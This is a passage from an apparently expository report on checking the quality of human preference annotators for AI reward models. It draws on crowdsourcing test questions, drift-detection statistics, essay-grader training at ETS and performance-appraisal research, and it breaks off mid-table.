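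Models can also match some groups better than others without anyone having chosen those groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different sociodemographic groups. How closely a model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group, but models tended to match the same groups more closely. Jha found that three AI graders similarly agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with its experts. A developer could thus report higher accuracy for the same grader by testing it against crowdworkers instead of experts.

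### What held-out annotators cannot reveal

A held-out test can give excellent results because disagreements were already removed from the data. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) held out one annotator's vote at a time in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and kept the cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. The counts imply that annotators were unanimous on roughly nine in ten pairs, which is so unusual for preference data that the published votes had probably been filtered for agreement. The analysis shows that strong preferences are more reproducible than weak ones, but it did not involve a reward model and provides little evidence of how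 well one would predict the preferences of annotators who did not supply its training data.

Annotators with different preferences may also agree because the outputs don't differ in the way that divides them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If both outputs are secular, religious and secular annotators may well choose the same one because it is warmer or clearer, and the reward model will seem to predict everyone's preferences.

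Sampled responses often vary too little to show how groups' preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in a response. But when the researchers sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 language models, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. PRISM's responses also lack variety, and standard training methods could not learn these value differences from them. Tests on PRISM may therefore understate how much reward models fail some groups. A developer who wants to find such failures has to choose outputs on which the groups could plausibly differ.

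Testing on OpenAI's unscreened annotators was even less likely to reveal a shared bias, because they came from the same vendors as the training annotators and presumably followed the same researchers' instructions. They were probably similar in background too. Among the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.

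InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin is an example of a problem that outside annotators can miss if they get the same instructions. They would probably reward hedging too, so the reward model would predict both groups' preferences well. A held-out test could have detected the problem only by using people who had not read those instructions, such as customers judging answers to their own questions.

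## Hidden test questions and the detection of drift

Hidden test questions let developers check annotators while they work. An entry test shows only how someone judged on one day, and a test on held-out annotators usually comes after a reward model has already learned from the data. Scale AI used hidden test questions in OpenAI's 2019 project, and CrowdFlower, which ran small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and other labour platforms, was using them about a decade earlier.

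### How CrowdFlower tested its workers

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, describe the procedure on a job for an online retailer. Workers saw a search query with a product and chose one of four labels. For the query "iPhone", an actual phone was "Matching" and a phone case was "Not Matching". The other labels were "Off Topic", for an unrelated product, and "Spam". CrowdFlower took its test questions from results that the retailer's experts had already judged.

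Workers first had to pass a 20-item training stage to be paid. After that, they got five test questions for every 20 ordinary items. Anyone who answered a test question wrongly immediately saw the right answer and the reason for it. CrowdFlower kept a running percentage of each worker's correct answers. If it fell too low, CrowdFlower warned the worker to reread the instructions and then, if necessary, blocked them.

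The feedback was useful because many people skip instructions until they make a mistake. But it also showed workers which items were tests. At CrowdFlower's rate, a worker would go through 100 test questions in 500 items and then start to see repeats. A worker's answer to a test question they recognise is weak evidence of how they judge other items. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, warn that workers can eventually identify all the test questions and build bots that answer those correctly and everything else at random.

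In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson and others at CrowdFlower proposed using a program to keep up the supply of test questions. The program takes an item with a known answer and introduces a specific mistake, so each new question tests for a particular kind of error. They report that this reduced manual work and improved the results. A developer could do the same with preferences, for instance by adding an invented web link to one of two similar answers, a fault that Anthropic's 2022 annotators often missed. However, this only shows whether people notice a planted fault, not how they choose between two sound answers with different strengths.

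### How the mix of answers shifts later judgments

Le and colleagues had noticed that workers learn which answer is usually right and apply this to later items. To test this, they randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the retailer's task. The versions differed only in their test questions, and about 83% of the ordinary items in each were "Not Matching".

| "Not Matching" among test questions | "Not Matching" items labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
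|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| 23% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| 47% | 77.4% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 82.8% | 79.0% |

Workers chose "Not Matching" more readily on other questions when it was the right answer to more of the test questions. The last group looks best partly because it favored the answer that was usually right. Someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored about 83%, higher than the average worker in any group.

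Le and colleagues therefore also measured the accuracy of the majority choice among several workers. It was highest, at 87.7%, for the group with 47% "Not Matching" test questions, compared with 85% for the group whose test questions resembled the ordinary work. They recommend an even mix of answers. The evidence for that advice is fairly weak, because they ran each version once, with 17 to 37 people passing the training stage, and the share of "Off Topic" questions also changed. The steady rise across all five groups is better evidence that the mix affects judgment.

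Developers can randomize the order of the two outputs to prevent a bias towards the first or second, but the correct answers to test questions can still favour a feature such as length. If the longer output is the right answer to 80% of the test questions, an annotator who always picks the longer one would score 80%, which is CrowdFlower's default pass mark. Careful annotators would learn the same shortcut from the feedback. Researchers can create such a pattern by accident, since they tend to choose examples that illustrate a point. They can check for it by calculating the test scores of simple rules, such as always choosing the longer, more cautious or more neatly formatted output.

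If researchers prefer the longer output in 60% of ordinary comparisons, a test set in which it wins half the time slightly misrepresents their standard and won't accurately estimate agreement on ordinary work. A developer could use a balanced set with feedback for teaching, and a random sample of ordinary comparisons without feedback for measurement. Annotators would also learn to recognise the measurement items more slowly.

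### How many test questions to ask

Test questions cost money and produce no new training data, but waiting for the reward model's accuracy to fall is a poor way to detect bad labels. In experiments with two kinds of reward model, Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that a sixth to a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal lost half its strength, and even then the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

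The proportion of test questions has mostly been a matter of habit. CrowdFlower's default was one in five, with a minimum accuracy of 80%. Bragg and colleagues looked at three research projects that hired people to label relations between things mentioned in a text. One used 13% test questions and a minimum accuracy of 67%, another 20% and 80%, and the third 30% and 85%. None of the teams explained how they chose these numbers.

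Bragg and colleagues replaced the fixed share with a program that decides what to do after each answer. It can give the worker a test question, give ordinary work, or dismiss the worker and hire another. The program assumes that workers are either skilled or unskilled, and that anyone may at some point stop trying and start guessing. It updates the probability of each possibility after every test answer, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over time. With *a* for the accuracy the employer wants, the rewards for ordinary work are:

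correct answer: +1  wrong answer: −a / (1 − a)

A worker whose accuracy is exactly *a* gains no points on average. For a target of 75%, a mistake subtracts three points, so three correct answers offset it.

In simulations, the program tested new workers at the start, then made about one question in six a test, with more tests after a wrong answer. If workers never stopped trying, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start. Continued testing is therefore worthwhile only if workers may get worse.

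The researchers also replayed real answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia entries. In the most favourable of three datasets, the program earned 111% more reward than a single block of tests at the start. It collected 2,656 labels that were 90.8% accurate, compared with 2,895 at 87.5% for the single block and 3,857 at 79.8% without any tests. The gain was 35% in another dataset. In the third, few workers met the target of 85%, and every policy lost points. Nobody had recorded the order of the workers' answers, so these data could not show a decline over time, and the case for continued testing depends on the simulations.

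Bragg and colleagues say test questions suit only work with objective answers. Such questions are less informative about preferences, even if annotators and researchers broadly share a standard. In the simulations, skilled workers were right about 90% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, so an unskilled worker was four times as likely to get a question wrong. An annotator who agrees with researchers 65% of the time is only about 1.5 times as likely to miss a test question as one who agrees 77% of the time, so it takes many more questions to tell these two apart.

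The same is true of detecting a decline. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an annotator's true agreement has fallen from 77% to 70%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the fall is real. The required number of test questions is approximately:

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.77 × 0.23) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.77 − 0.70) ]² ≈ 240

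The two square roots measure how much a single answer varies before and after the fall in agreement. The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the fall. The test flags an annotator who matches fewer than about 174 of the 240 gold labels. If one item in ten is a test question, the annotator will have produced 2,400 labels by the time they have answered all 240.

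The number of test questions needed to detect a drop depends heavily on its size. A drop to 60% takes only about 42 questions, but a drop to 74% takes about 1,250, so few developers will be able to detect small changes in individual annotators. Changes across a whole team are easier to detect, since 40 annotators can supply 240 answers by answering six test questions each. The annotators should get different questions, because if everyone judges the same six, one odd question can shift the whole team's result.

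### A running total as a quicker alarm

Waiting for a full batch of 240 is wasteful if an annotator starts guessing after the tenth question. Factories have long dealt with the same problem by using control charts, which update a total after every inspection. One common type, the cumulative sum chart, works like this for test questions:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 3 for a mismatch, or − 1 for a match)

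These are the same weights as in Bragg and colleagues' example with a 75% target. At 77% agreement, the total falls by an average of 0.08 points per question, so it keeps returning to zero. At 70% agreement, it rises by an average of 0.20 points per question. Because the total can't go below zero, months of good work can't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

The developer sets the level at which the total triggers an alarm. The table compares a level of 60 with the batches of 240, assuming that the annotator's agreement falls when the total is zero and a new batch is starting. All figures are approximate average numbers of test questions.

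| | Running total | Batches of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Between false alarms at 77% | 5,400 | 4,800 |
| Until an alarm after a fall to 70% | 270 | 300 |
| Until an alarm after a fall to 60% | 100 | 240 |
| Until an alarm after a fall to 50% (guessing) | 60 | 240 |

The running total detects a modest decline only slightly sooner than the other method, since both need a lot of evidence. When an annotator starts guessing, it detects the change four times as fast. If one item in ten is a test question, about 600 labels then need rechecking instead of 2,400.

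A lower alarm level would detect drift even sooner but cause more false alarms, which add up across a team. With 40 annotators, each on a separate chart, the team will have about one false alarm for every 135 test questions that each annotator answers. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing an annotator's recent work, but not dismissing them on that basis alone.

### Three causes of apparent drift

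A drop in test-question agreement that sets off an alarm may not be the annotators' fault. Suppose agreement fell from 77% in March to 70% in June. The annotators may have grown tired or picked up new habits, as exam graders also do. But the model's outputs may also have become closer in quality, making the right choice less clear. Or the researchers may have changed their minds about what they want and labelled the June questions by a different standard.

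A developer can tell these sources of drift apart with three checks. In the first, annotators rejudge a fixed set of old comparisons, and the developer scores them against the original gold labels. In the second, they judge new comparisons from the current model, which have new gold labels. In the third, researchers relabel the old comparisons.

| What changed | Agreement on fixed items | Agreement on refreshed items | Researchers relabel old items |
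|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Falls | Falls | Much as before |
| The outputs, which are closer in quality | Steady | Falls | Much as before |
| The researchers' standard | Steady | Falls | Differently |

Refreshed items measure how large the problem is in current work, but agreement on them falls in all three cases, so the other two checks are needed to identify the cause. If the outputs are the cause, researchers should also agree less with one another on the new comparisons. Several changes can happen together. For example, if agreement falls from 77% to 74% on fixed items and from 77% to 70% on refreshed ones, the annotators probably account for three of the seven points.

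More calibration makes sense if the annotators have changed. If the outputs have become closer in quality, more calibration may achieve little, and the developer should expect lower agreement or collect more judgments for each comparison. If the researchers have changed their minds, annotators need new instructions, and some of the older training data may need new labels.

Repeated test questions work only if annotators don't remember them. The developer should give no feedback on them, leave weeks between repeats and use only a few at a time. OpenAI avoided the problem in 2020 by showing annotators new summaries from the same two sources each time.

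Researchers also need to relabel without seeing their earlier choices. In an experiment by Wu, people compared texts and then failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter secretly switched one of their answers. A researcher asked to confirm an old gold label may similarly accept a choice they would no longer make, or never made. Even blind relabelling won't reproduce every label, so agreement with the old labels should be compared with how often researchers repeat their own choices after a week or two, when their standard has probably not changed.

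Dismissing annotators who fail the test questions can also cause drift, because the team's judgments may shift even if no individual's have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* indicates how large this shift can be. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from preference datasets changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Developers can separate this effect from real changes in judgment by tracking the same annotators over time.

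### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who starts copying an AI model's choices has also changed, but their agreement with researchers may stay the same or even rise. Most of the evidence on how common this is comes from writing tasks. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a 2023 study in which researchers asked 161 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to summarize scientific abstracts. The researchers estimated that about a third had used AI. In a second experiment, asking people directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%.

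Later estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on clues such as pasted text and could not confirm individual cases, but the gap is too large to be an artifact of the method. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

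Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated text. The true share is probably higher, since researchers with more crowdsourcing experience reported it more often. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom has advised it, argue that warnings about AI in online surveys are exaggerated and mix up separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study, also with Prolific employees among its authors, that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. An outside researcher praised the study but pointed out that people who use AI to answer are part of a wider problem of fraud.

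Nobody has published a comparable estimate of AI use among preference annotators, though one contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time". AI use is harder to detect in their work because a choice between two outputs has no writing style. Speed is also an unreliable clue. In the 2023 experiment, people who admitted using AI finished about 22% sooner, but in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), annotators who were openly given AI suggestions on subjective tasks worked no faster.

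Ordinary test questions are unlikely to catch annotators who copy an AI model's answers. Xu and Malkin note that AI models can answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people can. The same may be true of gold comparisons. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that GPT-4's choices in the MultiPref dataset were more closely related to human choices than two experts' choices were to each other. If a model matches the gold labels 80% of the time and an honest annotator matches them 77% of the time, the annotator would score higher by copying the model.

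Researchers could instead choose test questions on which leading models consistently disagree with the gold label. An annotator who copies one of those models would fail nearly all of these questions. Some honest annotators would also do badly, because they would choose the same answers as the model or because the gold labels are wrong. Researchers would have to check the gold labels especially carefully and replace the questions whenever annotators switch to a new model.

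Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no gold labels. The developer has an AI model judge the comparisons and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the developer checks whether an annotator agrees with other annotators more often on the same comparison than on two different ones. Suppose people choose output A in 70% of the comparisons where the model prefers A. An annotator who copies the model always chooses A, and so agrees with another annotator's choice 70% of the time, whether or not the two choices concern the same comparison. An honest annotator who also chooses A 70% of the time might agree with others on 68% of shared comparisons, but on only 58% of choices matched at random (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The ten-point difference comes from something that people saw and the model missed.

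To test this, the researchers replaced some of the annotators in MultiPref with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. The method worked best when the developer used the same AI model as the cheats. It needs several people to judge the same comparison, while InstructGPT's annotators mostly worked alone. An honest annotator who agreed with the model on everything would get the same score as someone who copied it.

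Annotators who look at an AI's answer before deciding for themselves are even harder to identify. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with 410 annotators, people often adopted the AI's suggestions and felt more confident in their work. Their labels differed significantly from those of people who worked without AI, and AI models appeared more accurate when evaluated against the assisted labels. A developer who tests a reward model on such labels could therefore mistake agreement with another AI for agreement with people.

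## How essay graders are trained and monitored

Testing companies were checking human judgments against agreed standards long before AI developers did. One of the largest, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), runs the TOEFL, an English test used mainly in university admissions, and the GRE, a US entrance test for graduate school. Both include written answers, and a candidate's result shouldn't depend on who grades them, so ETS trains, tests and supervises its graders closely. Its researchers have also run experiments on parts of this system. Such experiments are rare in preference annotation.

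### From scoring guide to certification

Graders work from a scoring guide that describes each score level. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how ETS wrote the guides for its current writing and speaking tasks. Staff grouped sample answers by quality, wrote down what distinguished the groups, tried the criteria on a random sample, and revised them where necessary. They then chose benchmark answers for each level and added notes explaining the scores. They set aside other answers, without notes, for testing graders.

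ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) requires several experts to agree on each benchmark's score. The benchmarks should also include different styles of answer at each score level, because graders might otherwise mistake one style for the standard.

Most TOEFL graders are experienced teachers or language specialists. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes a typical training sequence, in which graders study benchmark essays and the reasons for their scores, practise on other essays, and discuss where they differed from the experts. They must then pass a certification test. An ETS guideline gives the example of a test with 50 essays scored from 1 to 6, on which a grader must match the agreed score for at least 25 essays and be more than one point off for no more than two.

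The second condition makes the test stricter than its 50% pass mark suggests. In one group of experienced graders, 42% of scores were 4s, 30% were 3s and 17% were 5s. On 50 essays with that spread, someone who gave every essay a 4 would match the standard score about 21 times, be more than one point off about six times, and fail both conditions. If the test only required scores within one point of the standard, the same person would get nearly 90% without reading the essays.

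Certified graders also take a shorter calibration test before each session. According to McClellan, those who fail get more training and a second attempt, and those who fail again can't grade during that shift.

### Supervision during grading

Graders work in teams of about six to ten under a scoring leader, an experienced grader who re-reads a random sample of each person's essays. When the two disagree, the leader discusses the essay with the grader and corrects any mistake. If a grader's errors persist, ETS can cancel all of that grader's scores and have others regrade the essays.

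ETS also mixes essays with agreed scores into graders' ordinary work, much as CrowdFlower did with its test questions. At least two experts verify each agreed score. McClellan notes that these essays are clear examples of their level, so they expose graders who have misunderstood the guide but show little about how graders handle borderline cases. ETS therefore also has two people independently grade a random sample of essays, including borderline ones. Comparing their scores can't replace the check against agreed scores, since both graders may make the same mistake.

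The amount of checking depends on the staff. In one case study in *Best Practices*, a programme with a stable group of experienced graders used one test essay in every 20 and had two people grade 5% of essays. A programme that graded only occasionally used one test essay in every ten.

The first programme also checked its test essays every three months and flagged any essay if fewer than 60% of graders had matched its agreed score. An expert then decided whether the score was wrong or the essay was too close to the next level. Staff removed essays with wrong scores and turned some borderline essays into training examples. AI developers could do the same with gold comparisons that many otherwise reliable annotators get "wrong".

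### Human grades as training data

ETS now uses its graders much as AI developers use annotators. For the version of the TOEFL introduced in January 2026, an AI system trained on human grades scores the written and spoken answers. People grade the answers that the system scores with low confidence, and regularly check a random sample.

Manna and colleagues tested the system on 1,914 written answers that two people had also graded. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the two people's scores, while the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The system seems to match a human grader, but the comparison favours it, because an average of two scores contains less random error than a single score. If the graders' errors were independent, a third person's scores would be expected to correlate with that average at:

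0.85 / √((1 + 0.85)/2) = 0.88

The AI system was therefore probably slightly less accurate than another person would have been. The gap was larger for speaking, where the system reached 0.89 and the same calculation gives 0.97 for a third person. Developers who compare a reward model with the majority choice of several annotators need to make the same adjustment.

### How much of the accuracy comes from training

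*A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) tested how little training a grader needs. Attali recruited 48 people on Mechanical Turk, none of whom had substantial grading experience. They scored 20 essays from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score after each one. The session included no discussion or expert instruction and took 32 minutes on average.

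An exact match earned three points, and a score that was off by one earned one point. Eighteen people reached the pass mark of 38 points, and 14 of them then graded 100 more essays without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 graders who had at least nine months' experience and had each scored thousands of essays.

The newcomers did surprisingly well. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the essays' reference scores, compared with 0.88 for the experienced graders. This comparison favored the experienced graders because the reference was made up of their own scores. Attali found no significant difference between the groups on a fairer measure, which was how well the scores predicted the quality of a second essay by the same student.

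It is less clear how much the newcomers learned, because the training session was also the screening test and fewer than 40% passed. The median participant earned 35 points, roughly the score for giving every essay a 4. Among the 14 who continued, points earned in training correlated with later accuracy at 0.73, so the session worked well as a test.

Attali thinks feedback helped people align their scores. He contrasts his results with a 1961 study by Diederich, French and Carlton, in which 53 untrained readers graded 300 essays on a nine-point scale. Every essay in that study received at least five different grades, whereas Attali's 14 newcomers never gave an essay more than three different grades. But 53 readers choosing among nine grades can differ more than 14 choosing among six, and Attali had already removed the least accurate people.

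Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, compared two ways of teaching graders a shared standard from scored examples. Sixty-six graders on a practice writing test in Georgia studied the same benchmark essays. Half, chosen at random, worked alone and met one-on-one with a trainer twice. The others discussed the essays in groups led by a trainer. Afterwards, 62 of the 66 graders scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on four aspects of writing.

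Group discussion made almost no difference. Both groups matched the experts' scores about 71% of the time for ideas and about 76% of the time for organization. The margin of error was around four percentage points, so discussion may have helped or hurt slightly. All the participants had graded before, and there was no untrained group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the training helped or how well either method would work for beginners.

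The choice of essays mattered much more. Graders who had trained alone matched the final score for ideas 79% of the time when all four experts had independently agreed on it, but only 63% of the time when one expert had dissented. Raczynski had already dropped essays that split the experts evenly, so graders would presumably do worse on unselected essays. If developers kept each researcher's vote on gold comparisons, they could similarly tell when a mismatch is weak evidence against an annotator.

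Davis (2014) found more direct evidence of learning among experienced teachers who graded a speaking test. Before they were trained or saw the scoring guide, their severity and consistency were already typical of working graders, perhaps because they had heard example answers. Training then increased their agreement with one another and with the reference scores, but further experience changed their scoring little.

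### Whether a calibration test predicts later accuracy

In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 people graded 75 GRE essays as a calibration test and then another 100 to simulate ordinary work. Those who did better on the test tended to grade the later essays more accurately.

Longer tests predicted later accuracy better, but a test of just ten essays classified 87% of graders the same way as the full 75. How impressive this is depends on how many people passed the long test. If 87% did, a short test that nobody could fail would agree with it just as often. Ricker-Pedley also tried failing anyone whose score was far off on even one essay. This improved the correlation with later accuracy but made the short tests much worse at classifying people, presumably because a single mistake could decide the result.

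AI developers could run the same check by comparing annotators' entry-test scores with later audits of their work. This is worth doing because the two can differ widely, as they did for BeaverTails' annotators, whose early work fell far short of their test scores.

Graders may not need to calibrate every day. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), 46 experienced graders scored up to 630 essays each. Calibrating on the first day had an effect that lasted for at least three days of grading, and the researchers concluded that testing graders less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, these graders knew the scoring guide well. Preference annotators might need more frequent calibration when their instructions or the model's outputs change.

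### Separating a severe grader from a weak set of essays

A grader who gives lower scores than another may be more severe or may have received weaker essays. An agreement rate can't show which explanation is correct. Two graders might rank a set of essays identically but never give the same score, because one always scores a point lower.

Researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the two explanations. Linacre introduced it in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For any two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k:

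log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = ability − difficulty − severity − step(k)

P(k) is the probability that the essay gets a score of k, so the left side is the log-odds of the higher score. Each writer has an ability, each writing task has a difficulty and each grader has a severity. The step term allows for some scores being harder to reach than others; for example, moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 3 to 4. A computer estimates all these values together from the full set of scores.

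Suppose two graders give only 3s and 4s on the same task, with difficulty and the step set to zero. Both grade one shared set of essays, and each also grades a separate set. For simplicity, assume the essays within each set are equally good. The table gives the share of essays that received a 4, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Shared essays | Grader's own essays |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) |
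| Grader B | 73% (+1) | 73% (+1) |

The graders' log-odds differ by 2 on their separate sets. On the shared essays they differ by 1, which must come from A's greater severity. A's log-odds are also 1 lower on A's separate set than on the shared essays, so the writing in that set must be weaker. Half of the gap between the separate sets is therefore due to the grader and half to the essays. The model predicts that B would have given a 4 to 50% of the essays in A's separate set.

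If graders have no essays in common, there is no way to tell from the scores how much of the gap between them comes from the graders' severity and how much from the writers' ability, unless ETS distributed the essays at random. *Best Practices* recommends random distribution, and grading some essays twice provides the shared essays.

The model measures severity only relative to other graders, so it can't show that a whole team is too lenient. Raczynski also warns against automatically adjusting scores for severity. A severe grader may have scored a particular essay correctly, and adjusting that score would introduce an error. He considers it safer for experts to re-read the essays that a questionable grader scored close to a pass mark.

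Training doesn't remove differences in severity either. In a 1998 study by Weigle, 16 graders, half of them new to the work, became more consistent after training but still differed in how severely they graded.

### Changes in severity over time

Adjusting a grader's scores by a single estimate of severity assumes that the grader's severity stays constant. Congdon and McQueen tested this in 2000 by following 16 graders through seven days of scoring children's writing. Ten of them were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

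Leckie and Baird (2011) studied graders of a national English writing test for 14-year-olds in England. They found no general drift towards severity or leniency, but individual graders' severity varied over time. A steady team average can therefore hide changes in individual graders that matter to the candidates they grade. Novices, experienced graders and team leaders were similarly accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways.

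To check for drift between years, testing companies have current graders rescore old essays. In the first case study in *Best Practices*, the programme did this every year by mixing 2,000 essays from the previous three years into current work without labelling them as old. It raised an alarm if the average new score for essays at any original score level had moved by more than 0.25 points. Essays that originally got a 2, for example, had to average between 1.75 and 2.25.

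This rule can cause false alarms. Some essays get the top score partly by luck, so their second score will tend to be lower even if nobody's standard has changed. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 with an average of 3, and two independent gradings have a correlation of 0.8. Essays that first got a 5 would average about 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 the second time, and essays that first got a 1 would average about 1.4. Both shifts exceed the limit. A better baseline is the average change at each score level when a second person graded the same essays in the original year.

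AI developers can make the same mistake when they choose old comparisons to test for drift. If they keep only those that annotators originally got right, agreement starts at 100% and can only fall. The set also needs to include comparisons that annotators originally got wrong.

### What carries over to comparisons of model outputs

Severity matters much less when the same annotator compares two outputs. If an annotator's impression of each output is its quality minus that annotator's severity, then:

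(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

When one annotator compares two outputs, the annotator's severity cancels out, so preference data avoid a problem that testing companies spend a lot of effort on. The problem returns when annotators judge outputs one at a time, as they did for the BeaverTails safety labels. Someone who is quick to see harm will mark more answers unsafe, and a developer could use the Rasch model to tell this apart from an unusually harmful batch. Severity also doesn't cancel if one annotator rates output A and another rates output B.

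Differences in priorities remain in either case. Suppose output A is one unit more accurate and output B is one unit longer. One annotator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1, while another does the reverse:

first annotator: (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) = +1  second annotator: (1 × 1) − (2 × 1) = −1

If these differences are log-odds, as in InstructGPT's reward model, the first annotator chooses A 73% of the time and the second 27%. Essay readers differ in similar ways. In the 1961 study, they fell into five groups according to whether they mainly valued ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

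Experience may not reduce the weight people give to length. In Attali's study, experienced graders' scores were more closely related to essay length than newcomers' scores, although Attali had expected less qualified graders to rely on length as a shortcut. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer essays often contain more ideas. The TOEFL's AI system also uses the number of sentences as one of its measures of content.

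Benchmark essays also have some advantages over typical gold comparisons, because several experienced graders agree on their scores and ETS reviews the essays that cause trouble. A researcher gold label may be the choice of one person, who may also have written the instructions. Using a panel reduces the influence of individual mistakes and tastes, although people who have worked together for years may share some of the same mistakes and tastes.

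Essay graders also often see hundreds of answers to the same question, with benchmarks for that question. Preference annotators may move from a poem to a medical query within minutes, so a gold comparison helps them less with the next item. On some tests, graders train on a few questions and then score answers to others, which is closer to the annotators' situation. But Attali's newcomers trained and worked on a single question, so their success doesn't show how well short training would transfer to other questions.

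Random errors also matter more in essay grading than in preference annotation, because an essay score affects one candidate, who gains nothing if a grader's mistakes average out across thousands of others. It is therefore worth paying a second person to read the same essay, whereas an AI developer can often do better by spending the money on new comparisons.

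## Rater training in performance appraisal

Employers have much the same problem as testing companies, but less control over their raters. Supervisors rate employees they work with every day, and their ratings influence pay and promotion. These ratings commonly show leniency, a general tendency to give favourable scores, and halo, in which one good trait or a general impression affects every score. With halo, a punctual salesperson also gets high marks for planning and product knowledge.

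After redesigning rating forms did little for accuracy, many industrial psychologists turned to training the raters. They often assigned people at random to different kinds of training and measured their accuracy afterward. Their results therefore bear on whether feedback changes how people judge or developers simply keep the raters who already agreed with them, a question that OpenAI's summarization projects left open.

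### Training against leniency and halo

*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes an early form of rater error training from 1948, in which a trainer defined halo and leniency and then told raters to avoid them. Later versions added practice. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975), Latham, Wexley and Pursell randomly assigned 60 managers at a large corporation to a workshop, a group discussion or a control group. In the workshop, managers rated people on videotape and got feedback on their errors. Six months later, the workshop group made fewer errors than the discussion group.

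Psychologists usually measured the success of training by the pattern of the scores. A lower average meant less leniency, and weaker correlations between scores for different qualities meant less halo. This was convenient because nobody had to find out how well the employees had performed. But *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) found conflicting definitions of these rating errors, and conflicting methods of measuring them, across more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977.

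The field assumed that fewer rating errors meant more accurate ratings, as the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) points out. The psychologist John Bernardin admitted in 1978 that this was only an assumption. According to Stamoulis, just three published studies of error training had tested it before 1981.

### Fewer errors, but lower accuracy

None of the three studies found an improvement in accuracy. In the first, from 1975, Borman found that halo fell after training but accuracy showed no clear trend. Borman then adapted the managers' workshop for college students in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979). The students rated short videotapes of actors following scripts for two jobs. Halo fell again, but accuracy did not improve.

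Bernardin and Pence reported a worse result in 1980. They measured accuracy by the average distance between a rater's scores and target scores from a separate group of people. After error training, undergraduates gave lower average scores, and their scores for different qualities were less closely related. Both changes counted as improvements by the usual measures, but the trained raters' scores were less accurate than those of untrained raters.

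In a hypothetical example of how both can happen, a supervisor rates two employees from 1 to 7 on planning and teamwork, before and after a course that warns against high and uniform scores.

| | Employee A: planning, teamwork | Employee B: planning, teamwork | Average distance from true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | |
| Before the course | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.25 |
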